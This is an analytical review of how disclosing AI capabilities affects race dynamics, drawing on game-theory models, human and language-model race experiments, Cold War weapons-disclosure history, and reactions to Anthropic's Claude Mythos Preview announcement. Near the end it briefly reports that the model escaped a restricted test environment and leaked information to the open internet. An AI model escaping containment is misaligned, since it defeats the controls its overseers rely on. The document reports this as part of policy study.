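When capability varies widely, public information is much more dangerous than private information. Under private information, a dangerous winner must be a weak state, so both states must be weak, and the chance of that falls with the square of $\mu$. Under public information, the danger comes from a close race, and two strong states can be as close as two weak ones. When capability varies little, public information is slightly safer, even in a winner-takes-all race. The case against publishing capabilities therefore requires both a winner-takes-all race and skill that matters a good deal compared with corner-cutting.

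The column for no information describes a race in which states don't know their own capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that such a race is always at least as safe as one in which they do. This doesn't show that a laboratory should avoid testing its own models, because capability in the equations means strength in research, and safety is something a state simply chooses. A real laboratory cannot tell which safeguards it needs until it has measured what a model can do, and the equations leave this out.

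### When luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race at different levels of decisiveness, with $\mu$ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Public information was safer when decisiveness was below about 6, and private information was safer above that. As the table shows, the two are equally safe again when decisiveness is infinite.

Close races become safer quickly as luck enters. Two states that know they are exactly level each have an even chance of winning. A small cut in safety raises a state's chance at a rate of $m/4$, and winning is worth $\eta s$ more to it than losing. It stops cutting when that gain equals the loss from winning less safely half of the time, at

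$$s=\frac{2}{m\eta}$$

or at complete safety if the fraction is greater than 1. With an enmity of 0.9, level rivals choose a safety of 0.11 when $m=20$ and 0.37 when $m=6$, and take full precautions once $m$ falls to about 2.2. A gap helps at every stage. At $m=6$, a leader that is half a unit ahead chooses 0.63 and its rival 0.29. Under private information, safety improves more slowly as luck increases, because the stronger states were already fairly careful and a state's chance of winning depends less on small changes in performance.

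It is hard to tell whether AI's decisiveness is above or below the crossing point. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to quantify and suggest using states' beliefs as a guide, since a government that expects fast and certain progress probably thinks the race is decisive. They expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high when a technology improves on an existing one or the race is in its final stages. AI could fit either description. If developers can predict how much a larger training run will improve a model, a lead in chips reliably produces a lead in capability, and the race is decisive. But a weaker laboratory has a real chance if the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

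The value of 6 also comes from one choice of $\mu$ and $\eta$, and it has no units that would allow comparison with a benchmark score. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with historical races, including the missile gap and Sputnik, but they chose cases that fit each combination of information and gap. The cases therefore show that the mechanisms are possible, but not how often they operate.

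### The size of the gap and the sharing of safety

If capabilities are public and luck plays no part, the leader's safety falls steadily as the laggard closes in. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find a less uniform pattern in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states decide when to deploy a risky technology and can wait to learn how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids the risky technology until it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it deploys the technology while it is still behind, and the shared risk falls when it catches up.

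Models disagree about how much harm leakage does. In the Emery-Xu model, information that helps a laggard improve brings the two states closer and makes both less careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the same help could reduce the risk between bitter enemies by removing the laggard's reason to gamble. The results differ because the laggard makes a single choice of safety in the first model and decides when to deploy in the second. Governments' decisions are more like those in the second, but governments would have to judge how hostile a rival was and how close it was in capability before relying on the result.

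Emery-Xu and colleagues also extend their model to let the loser cause a disaster. The winner determines a share $\gamma$ of overall safety, and the loser determines the rest. As the loser's share grows, both states invest less in safety, because more of the benefit of each state's precautions goes to the other. With an enmity of 0.9 and equal shares, safety under no information falls to 55% of what it would be if only the winner mattered, unless states already had more than enough incentive to take full precautions. Runners-up in AI also train, test and release models that can go wrong, so a $\gamma$ well below 1 seems realistic. A leader then has a direct interest in how careful the laggard is, which is one reason to publish safety methods.

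However, safety methods can also encourage a rival to take risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when competing states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer does less good than it seems to, because the states respond by taking more risk. This response can cancel the safety gain or reverse it. A published technique for keeping AI agents under control might therefore persuade a cautious rival to deploy agents it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

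A leader can also bargain with its know-how. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Because the laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, the pact can hold where a leader's promise of payment would not be credible. Neither side needs perfect monitoring. When the rewards of being ahead are high, though, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A developer that has already published its discoveries can no longer offer them in such a pact.

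### Seeing a rival slow down

States in the Emery-Xu model choose once and cannot react to each other. In a longer race, information also lets each side respond to the other's restraint. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that exchange and ask what each firm needs to see. They write about two companies but suggest the players could also be countries.

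In one model, two companies develop their technology at the same constant speed until one stops, and a company that stops cannot restart. The hazard of a disaster that ends all profits never falls as the leading technology advances, and it disappears once development stops. Each company earns more from better technology and less when its rival improves. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the proportional gain in profit from going slightly further, with the rival frozen at the same level, equals the hazard. A company that stops there knows its rival will notice and have no reason to go on.

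This reasoning fails if companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A company that stops may then lose ground for a long time before its rival reacts, and there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each company would prefer the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under a condition on payoffs, the expected overshoot beyond the threshold shrinks at least proportionally as the average detection delay falls.

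In a further version of the model, each company suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, better monitoring can make the outcome worse before it makes it better. When a company can soon check whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for proof, so both wait. Monitoring must become much faster before stopping early is attractive again. A government that only partly improves its reporting could therefore lose an understanding that depended on neither side being able to check the other.

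*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, separates what a company has built from what it has released. At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company is above the threshold, and the hazard does not fall as its distance above the threshold grows. A company's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

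The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate that would have the same effect on the value of racing as the changing hazard does. If it is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the companies cannot sustain a safe common pace, because each does better by racing. Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the companies expect of each other. Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing at full speed is not.

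Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a model stays hidden for a lag of length $L$ before deployment reveals it. A company that breaks the pace can then build a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival sees anything. If the hazard stays in the middle range, pacing survives only when the lag is shorter than some limit, which is longer when both companies think the technology is more dangerous. With a constant hazard and illustrative values from elsewhere in the paper ($\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, a discount rate of 3 and $g=0.5$), the limit is 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Above a hazard of 1 the companies can tolerate any lag, and below 0.5 no amount of openness sustains the pace.

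This gives a precise reason to disclose unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a third-party evaluator inside the company could shorten or remove the lag. Anthropic's account of two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5 partly served the same purpose, but a rival could rely more on an inspector who reports regularly than on a company that chooses when to disclose.

Both papers assume that the players agree about the danger and earn continuing profits for as long as no disaster occurs. These assumptions don't fit a government that expects a single decisive victory or thinks the danger is exaggerated. In the example, a state that put the hazard at 0.4 would race even if it could see into every American laboratory.

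### People and language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had paid online volunteers play a simple version of such a race in pairs, with each player running a company that was developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth it ended with a probability of 20% following each round. The player who had moved further won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it.

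The winner then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 90% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 90% chance of ending with nothing.

Neither of the two hypotheses registered before data collection held up. Players chose Unsafe about equally often under the 60% and 90% maximums, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. By contrast, an evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, predicts 98% Unsafe play under the 60% maximum and 2% under the 90% maximum at its standard settings. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the general pattern only by adding a lot of random behaviour to the model.

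The other player's last move did predict Unsafe play. In a level race, a player who had just played Safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players also seemed more careful when ahead. When both had just played Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice fell by about a quarter with each step of lead. But this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It is barely significant in one version of the analysis ($p=0.048$) and not significant in another ($p=0.113$), and the estimate is in the opposite direction for leaders who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, and they describe them as associations, not causes.

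The payoff rules may also explain some of the effect of falling behind. Only a winner or a tied player risked a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe in every round and earn more each time without risk. In a real race, an AI laboratory in second place can suffer an accident too.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, which Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano, through 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5, to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Individual people varied widely in how they played, while most models kept to a narrow range.

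How often a model chooses Unsafe doesn't show that it understands the race. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37.0% of the time and an expected payoff 16.7% of the time. Replacing the names of the two choices with arbitrary letters changed its play, although the game was the same. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33.1%) than when it was in front (19.7%). Under the two highest settings of a prompt about the executive's attitude to risk, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50.2%) than when it was in front (63.2%).

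None of this work varied what the players knew about each other. The volunteers always saw the opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, and every language model saw the same state of the race before it acted. The experiments can therefore show how players behave under public information, but not whether they would behave more safely without it. They neither support nor refute the central prediction of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, that knowledge calms rivals who are far apart in the race and alarms those who are close.

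A direct test would need only small changes to the existing game. The experimenters could hide the opponent's progress from some pairs and give one side a large head start in others, since a gap in the original game grows by at most half a step per round. They could also show progress but hide safety choices, or do the reverse. The current experiment shows players both, but an AI developer can publish scores without describing its safeguards. Players responded strongly to an opponent's last move, which suggests that learning about a rival's care may affect people more than learning about its strength. Using language models as players would make such tests cheap, but until a model passes the comprehension test, its answers would be weak evidence about governments.

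### Which disclosures calm and which alarm

A benchmark score calms or alarms a rival depending on the gap it reveals. In the Emery-Xu model, both sides become more careful when they learn that one has a large lead, and less careful when they learn that they are nearly equal. A developer therefore cannot predict the effect of its system card without knowing the rival's strength, which it usually knows less well than its own results. The model also does not cover the case where only one side publishes. It assumes that either both states know each other's strength or neither does, whereas American companies may be informing a rival that reveals much less about itself.

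The calming effect of a large lead also depends on the laggard having no better option than to accept it. Capabilities are fixed in the model, so a state that learns it is behind cannot spend more to catch up. A real government can, as the United States did when it wrongly believed it trailed the Soviet Union in missiles. It can also steal the leader's work or attack its data centres. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a rival may use force to prevent a shift in power, but they leave out this possibility to study accidents. A card that showed an overwhelming American lead might therefore reduce corner-cutting in Chinese laboratories but increase the risk of sabotage.

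Disclosures can also change what a rival believes about the race itself. Evidence that capability rises predictably with computing power would suggest high decisiveness and so more reason to cut corners, while evidence that progress is uneven or depends on luck would suggest the opposite. The models assume that both sides already know the decisiveness, so they cannot show how strongly governments would react to such evidence.

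Fudenberg and Koh's work supports disclosing evidence of restraint, such as reports that a company has paused, that it has built a model but not released it, or that an outside evaluator has checked both. These reports are useful only if they arrive quickly and the rival believes them. Incident reports could help too, since a rival that becomes convinced of a shared danger has more reason to keep to a common pace. This goes a little beyond Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which everyone knows the hazard from the start.

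The biggest omission in these race models is leakage. In all of them except the pact in *The IAEA Solution*, learning about a rival changes what a state chooses but does not make it better at research. A system card may do both. This effect can be added by hand to the earlier example, in which two states have capabilities of 0.5 and 1.5, an enmity of 0.9 and a race without luck. The risk of disaster there is 21% when capabilities are private and zero when they are public. If disclosure also raises the laggard's capability by 0.1, the leader still takes full precautions. If the gain is 0.29, the risk is back at 21%, and any larger gain makes publishing riskier than staying silent.

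For two states at 2.0 and 2.5, publication does harm even without leakage, and know-how that reaches the laggard adds to that harm. So a developer would want to remove details of method most carefully when the race is close, which is also when its scores are most alarming. A large lead leaves more room for mistakes, though a laggard that is far behind may have more to learn from each document.

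## What openness gave and cost in weapons history

The race models show how a disclosure might change a rival's behavior, but most of them leave out leakage, and none can predict how strongly a real government would react. Weapons history includes cases of both reassurance and leakage. Historians usually know what a government revealed and what its rival did next. They know less about the rival's reasons, particularly on the Soviet side, where much of the evidence comes from memoirs and public statements.

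### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released a book-length account of how the Manhattan Project had built the atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist on the project, had been writing the account since 1944 without knowing whether it would be published. The first printing was about 1,000 copies, but in September Princeton University Press put Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945) on general sale.

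In an account later published by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, Smyth recalled that official disclosure had support both from people who wanted to reveal as much as possible and from those who wanted to reveal as little as possible. The scientists thought citizens needed the facts to judge the new weapon. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to limit what anyone could say. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, Groves used his foreword to tell readers not to ask for more and to threaten anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission with severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

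Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, wrote rules for what the book could contain. The rules allowed basic nuclear physics but excluded the design of the bomb, above all implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. They also excluded the chemistry and metallurgy done at Los Alamos. Smyth's table of contents reflects these rules, with three chapters on reactors and plutonium, three on separating uranium isotopes, and only one on the bomb. Groves thought that rivals would soon learn from the newspapers which production methods had worked, so he guarded the details. His critics thought the broad outline was the more valuable part, because anyone who followed it would work out the details along the way.

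The Soviet Union quickly translated the Smyth Report. In 1948, the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the versions and found a telling difference. A sentence in the Army's printing mentioned that fission by-products had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from running. That sentence was cut from the Princeton edition, but it appears in the Russian one, which was presented as a translation of the Princeton text. Kramish took this as proof that at least one Soviet specialist had read the report closely. The British edition of 1945 also kept the sentence, so the translators may not have needed the scarce Army printing, but they probably noticed that the editions differed. The deletion may even have drawn their attention to the sentence.

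It is harder to say how much the book helped, because the Soviet project was already running and also had spies. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, date the order to resume uranium research to September 1942 and the founding of the project's main laboratory to April 1943. They work at the institute that grew out of that laboratory and have an interest in stressing Soviet achievement, but they support these dates with archived orders. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a discussion of Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*, recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on secrets from December 1943 until the summer of 1948, including some from Los Alamos. He and Ted Hall warned that the simplest design, which fires one piece of bomb material into another, would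 fizzle with plutonium, and they supplied clues about implosion, which Smyth had left out. The book showed Soviet scientists the scale and general direction of a successful programme.

A published book was easier to share than stolen documents. Only Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the project, and Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, could see all the intelligence, and they set up separate teams to check it because they feared that some of it was planted. But they could give the translated book to any engineer. It circulated so widely that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read a copy in a labour camp and later lectured on it to fellow prisoners.

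The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the book appeared. Groves had expected the American monopoly to last at least 20 years. Fuchs was spying for the Soviets and a Soviet laboratory was already at work, so the book probably saved them months rather than years, but historians cannot test that estimate.

Sources also disagree about what the Smyth Report left out. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls it brilliantly misleading because Smyth emphasized the physics when the harder problems lay in chemistry, engineering and metallurgy. Von Hippel's reply, *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, argues that it marked out what the public could know. Even if the emphasis did mislead readers, it could not have long misled the Soviet government, which had Fuchs's notes. Readers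 without secret information could also work out a good deal. A letter to the Princeton Alumni Weekly describes how physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb studied the physics behind the report and submitted their own book in 1946. Security concerns delayed it until 1948, and officials persuaded them to drop a discussion of implosion.

Nothing suggests that the Smyth Report reassured Moscow, and Groves did not intend it to. An earlier disclosure had gone badly in a different way. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman casually told Stalin that the United States had a new and very destructive weapon, without calling it an atomic bomb. Stalin had known about the bomb project longer than Truman had. According to Schweber and colleagues, he learned from the remark that Truman didn't want to tell him much. Truman could not have foreseen this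 because he did not know what Stalin already knew.

The openness was also one-sided. American aircraft detected the 1949 Soviet test from radioactive particles in the air, and Truman announced it to show that the United States was still in control. Gordin argues that the Soviet government had never planned to announce the test. The government did not officially confirm it until 1951.

### Missile claims and Sputnik

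In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated his country's strength, boasting that its factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as an attempt to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did privately estimate that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, but the American government responded by building its own. When it discovered the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

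Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode to illustrate private information. The United States thought it was weak, so it took risks that it might have avoided if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims with real numbers. The paper's own figures support only part of this account. If the United States was racing because it believed it was behind, it should have slowed down on learning that it was ahead by ten to one, but it built more than 95% of its 1965 missile force after that. Some of those missiles were probably on order before 1961, and a programme of that size is hard to stop. Still, the mistaken estimate explains the start of the build-up much better than its scale.

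The case also fits the model poorly. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish races to invent a technology from races to accumulate weapons, and they model the first kind. A count of missiles belongs to the second and is weak evidence of whether engineers cut corners on safety. The United States was also reacting to a loud claim that it couldn't check, rather than to silence, and the model doesn't include false disclosures. The case is therefore better evidence that bluffing can alarm a rival than that secrecy does.

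Sputnik was a real achievement that anyone with a radio could confirm. President Eisenhower made the speed of the American satellite programme a priority only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a public race between close rivals, in which their model predicts that both sides will cut safety. The failed launch may be a sign of haste, though new rockets often failed in those years. But the American government responded mainly by speeding up, which a state in the model cannot do.

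The two episodes are also hard to separate. The rocket that carried Sputnik was a version of the Soviet long-range missile, so the launch made Khrushchev's boasts more believable. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the missile race as a case of private information with a large gap and the space race as a case of public information with a small one, but American leaders faced both at once. The record does support the conclusion that a rival's visible success can release money and political attention very quickly and make the rival's unproven claims more frightening.

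Emery-Xu and colleagues offer South Africa as a counterexample, in which secrecy kept things calm. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. But its refusal to open its reactors to inspectors made the United States suspicious enough to stop supplying nuclear fuel. South Africa also had few neighbours able to build a bomb in reply, so publicity might not have started a race either.

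### When a secret supports deterrence

Khrushchev's bluff hid weakness, and a state can have better reasons than his to hide weakness. In *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2012) criticises nuclear disarmament campaigners who assume that more openness always makes everyone safer. He argues that while nuclear weapons exist, openness could sometimes undermine deterrence, for example by prompting an arms build-up or making nuclear use more likely. He wants governments to ask whether a disclosure is desirable before they promise it.

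Britain faced a conventional version of this problem in the early 1930s, when France wanted inspections as part of any agreement to limit armies and air forces. The British Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far some stocks of war material had run down, and that low stocks were acceptable only while other countries didn't know about them. Ministers feared that the French would realise how little Britain's guarantee of their security against Germany was worth. British resistance helped cause the talks to fail. Coe and Vaynman found this reasoning in the cabinet's papers, which makes it one of the better-documented cases.

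In that model, any gain a rival makes from inspections comes at the inspected state's expense. In the British case, the danger came as much from an ally losing confidence as from an enemy gaining an advantage. But secrecy left France relying on a promise that Britain was poorly equipped to keep. Such secrecy also works only until someone finds out. The Soviet Union benefited from a similar secret between 1957 and 1961, until the United States learned how few missiles it had.

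### Inspections refused

Officials understood early in the Cold War that inspectors learn more than they come to check. In a 1951 report that Coe and Vaynman quote, the CIA called this extra information "collateral" and tried to work out which side would gain more of it. The CIA expected the United States to learn more about general conditions, because Soviet society was so closed, and the Soviet Union to gain heavily on atomic research, where it then knew less.

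In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to doubtful sites. According to Daley's War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* (2026), Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

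The Soviet Union had long said that compulsory inspections were a cover for espionage. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman cite a top-secret American paper from 1963, which concluded that Soviet leaders worried mainly that visitors would collect targeting information for a strike on their forces, and secondarily about letting a foreign authority operate on Soviet soil. Most of this evidence is American opinion about Soviet motives. But the Soviet Union had accepted inspections under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where inspectors would see no Soviet military secrets. This suggests that it did not object to inspections on principle.

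Fear of spying explains only part of the dispute. A government that accepted three visits had already accepted some spying, and four more seem unlikely to have changed the military balance. Daley points out that no scientist had calculated either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt or exposure a government would tolerate. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures. Neither side was wholly sincere throughout the period. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe at home, confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad.

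Satellites later solved a similar problem without inspectors. When the United States proposed freezing missile numbers in 1964, the Soviet Union again refused inspections, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept inspections of their own plants. Once satellites could count missile silos reliably, the two governments agreed to limit launchers in SALT I, signed in 1972. They limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could not see the missiles themselves.

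Iraq's case had the worst outcome. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors checked whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq at first concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one, and the inspectors learned of these only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 Iraq had suspended the programmes, but it kept obstructing inspections. The United States treated the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003, although Iraq no longer had such weapons.

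Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors to what else they could see. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal banned weapons work. Most of the obstruction happened at sites connected with his security. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether yielding to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

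Few arms control disputes have left such direct evidence of the refusing side's thinking as these recordings, which are more persuasive than the usual memoirs. Even so, investigators after the war preferred another explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to believe he still had the weapons. He may have had both motives. Coe and Vaynman also claim that fully open inspections would have prevented the war, but this is less certain. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and an American government that wanted Saddam gone might not have believed a clean report.

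### Why the INF Treaty succeeded

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Their mobile launchers could move at night and escape satellites, so each side needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors see stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics objected that it would have opened even cereal factories to inspection.

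When talks resumed in 1985, the hardest problem was a Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage without opening the missile's canister. Inspectors could learn from it whether a banned missile was leaving and very little else, much as they would with the information barriers proposed for warhead inspections. The United States also settled for continuous monitoring of one production site on each side, and accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. Soviet officials were still watching closely for leakage, and later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

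Soviet leaders also changed their view of how dangerous inspections were. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that inspections of conventional forces would expose the disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspections had basically been meant to hide weaknesses. Soviet leaders decided that exposing these weaknesses would mostly embarrass the generals, whereas Britain in the 1930s had feared that exposing its own would lose it an ally. At one point the Soviet Union proposed more inspection than the United States would accept.

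Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty became possible because both sides now thought inspections safe. The scanner is strong evidence for this, because it removed a specific obstacle. The change in Moscow is more ambiguous evidence, because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted agreements with the West for economic and political reasons, and leaders who want a treaty tend to judge its risks small. Inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

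### Yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual reports instead, and they expanded the scheme in 1991. The reports cover subjects including high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. Each government files its report with the United Nations and chooses whether to make it public or restrict it to other members.

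Members have agreed that they should all file returns, but through the 2010s fewer than half did in a typical year, and no one checks the contents. There is little sign that the returns have changed any government's opinion of another. The Soviet Union sent returns from 1987 while it ran a huge secret weapons programme. Russia admitted to the programme in its 1992 return, after defectors had described it to Western governments. An honest return could help a member that wants to know whom to ask about a new laboratory, but a government worried about another's weapons work has no reason to rely on that country's returns.

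Restricting a return instead of publishing it does little to prevent leakage to a rival, because every other member of the convention still receives it, including the states that the filing state might fear. Restriction does keep the return from the filing state's own public and from independent experts who could spot a gap or a contradiction. It therefore gives up some reassurance without much gain in security, unless the filing state mainly fears terrorists or commercial competitors.

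Proposals for inspections met familiar objections. In their history of the Soviet programme, cited by Coe and Vaynman, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991 despite what it had learned about that programme. Its main aim was to protect its own biodefence work. Daley adds disputes over commercial confidentiality and export controls, and notes that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

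### From weapons to AI

These cases are most useful for understanding how governments interpret each other. Officials in Washington saw Iraqi obstruction as a sign of guilt and believed a Soviet boast, and Stalin learned more from what Truman withheld than from what he said. A government that reads an American system card will also interpret it based on its existing beliefs and its spies' reports, so a developer can't judge the card's effect from the text alone.

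The history is a poorer guide to how fast a rival can turn leaked know-how into capability. Soviet scientists who had read the Smyth Report still needed uranium and an enormous industrial complex, so early American plans for international control tried to control uranium ore instead of secrets. A Chinese laboratory that reads about a new AI training method already has engineers, data centres and models to try it on, even if it has fewer advanced chips than its American competitors, so it might use the method within weeks. Disclosing a method could therefore help a rival more in AI than the Smyth Report's broad outline did, although disclosing hardware needs might help less, since the rival would still have to obtain the hardware.

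Another large difference is that private companies own the AI systems. Groves could decide what the whole project would reveal and enforce his decision with the Espionage Act. Each AI company decides for itself what to disclose and can change its policy, as OpenAI did on product names between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. Companies also have customers and investors to impress. Khrushchev meant his boasts for foreign governments, whereas a company may exaggerate a benchmark score to attract buyers and accidentally alarm a foreign ministry. Gorbachev could overrule his generals and open a factory to inspectors. An American president who offered inspections of a private laboratory would need legal authority over it, and the company would have commercial secrets to protect as well as national ones.

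Commercial sale also lets rivals test a released model for themselves, a check they lacked in the 1950s. A developer therefore can't bluff about the model for long or reassure anyone by understating its abilities. Safeguards hide some abilities from these tests, but rivals are more uncertain about models that companies haven't released. Those models are more like the Soviet missiles of 1958, which outsiders could assess only from claims and partial intelligence.

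The pace of AI development would strain every arrangement described here. The INF talks took seven years, including a break, and the Group of Scientific Experts, whose work later helped to verify a nuclear test ban, needed two decades. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and a successor in November. A yearly declaration like those under the Biological Weapons Convention would describe AI models that companies had already replaced. This pace also makes some disclosures less harmful, because a description of a laboratory's defences goes out of date sooner. A general insight, such as which approach works, stays useful for longer, and the Soviet Union got this kind of information from the Smyth Report.

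Daley draws a warning from the test-ban dispute that applies even if governments find faster procedures. Better analysis makes it easier to catch a forbidden training run, but it also helps with collateral inference, or working out secrets from data released for another purpose, often by combining sources. A state that fears this will share less, which will leave its rival with more doubt, and opponents of the agreement will use that doubt to demand more access. He also thinks the older agreements depended partly on each superpower accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. A government that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the AI race does not have that reason for restraint.

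## How Chinese officials and analysts responded to American AI disclosures

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, in one of the most closely watched AI disclosures of the year. The evidence of how China responded comes from journalists, officials speaking anonymously, and Chinese analysts who work for the state or sell advice to companies. Historians of the weapons cases can consult cabinet papers, Politburo records and Saddam Hussein's tapes, but nothing comparable exists yet for this announcement. The available accounts do have one advantage over memoirs, because people gave their reactions within days or months, before anyone knew how things would turn out.

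### What Anthropic published and what it held back

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, summarised the announcement in *Claude Mythos*, a survey of reactions to it. According to the survey, Anthropic said the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, and had also escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic described some of the model's discoveries in a technical post and warned that life was about to become very difficult for people in computer security.

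Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave a limited version to selected organisations for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised them $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Outsiders learned that many such flaws existed but could not use the model to look for them.

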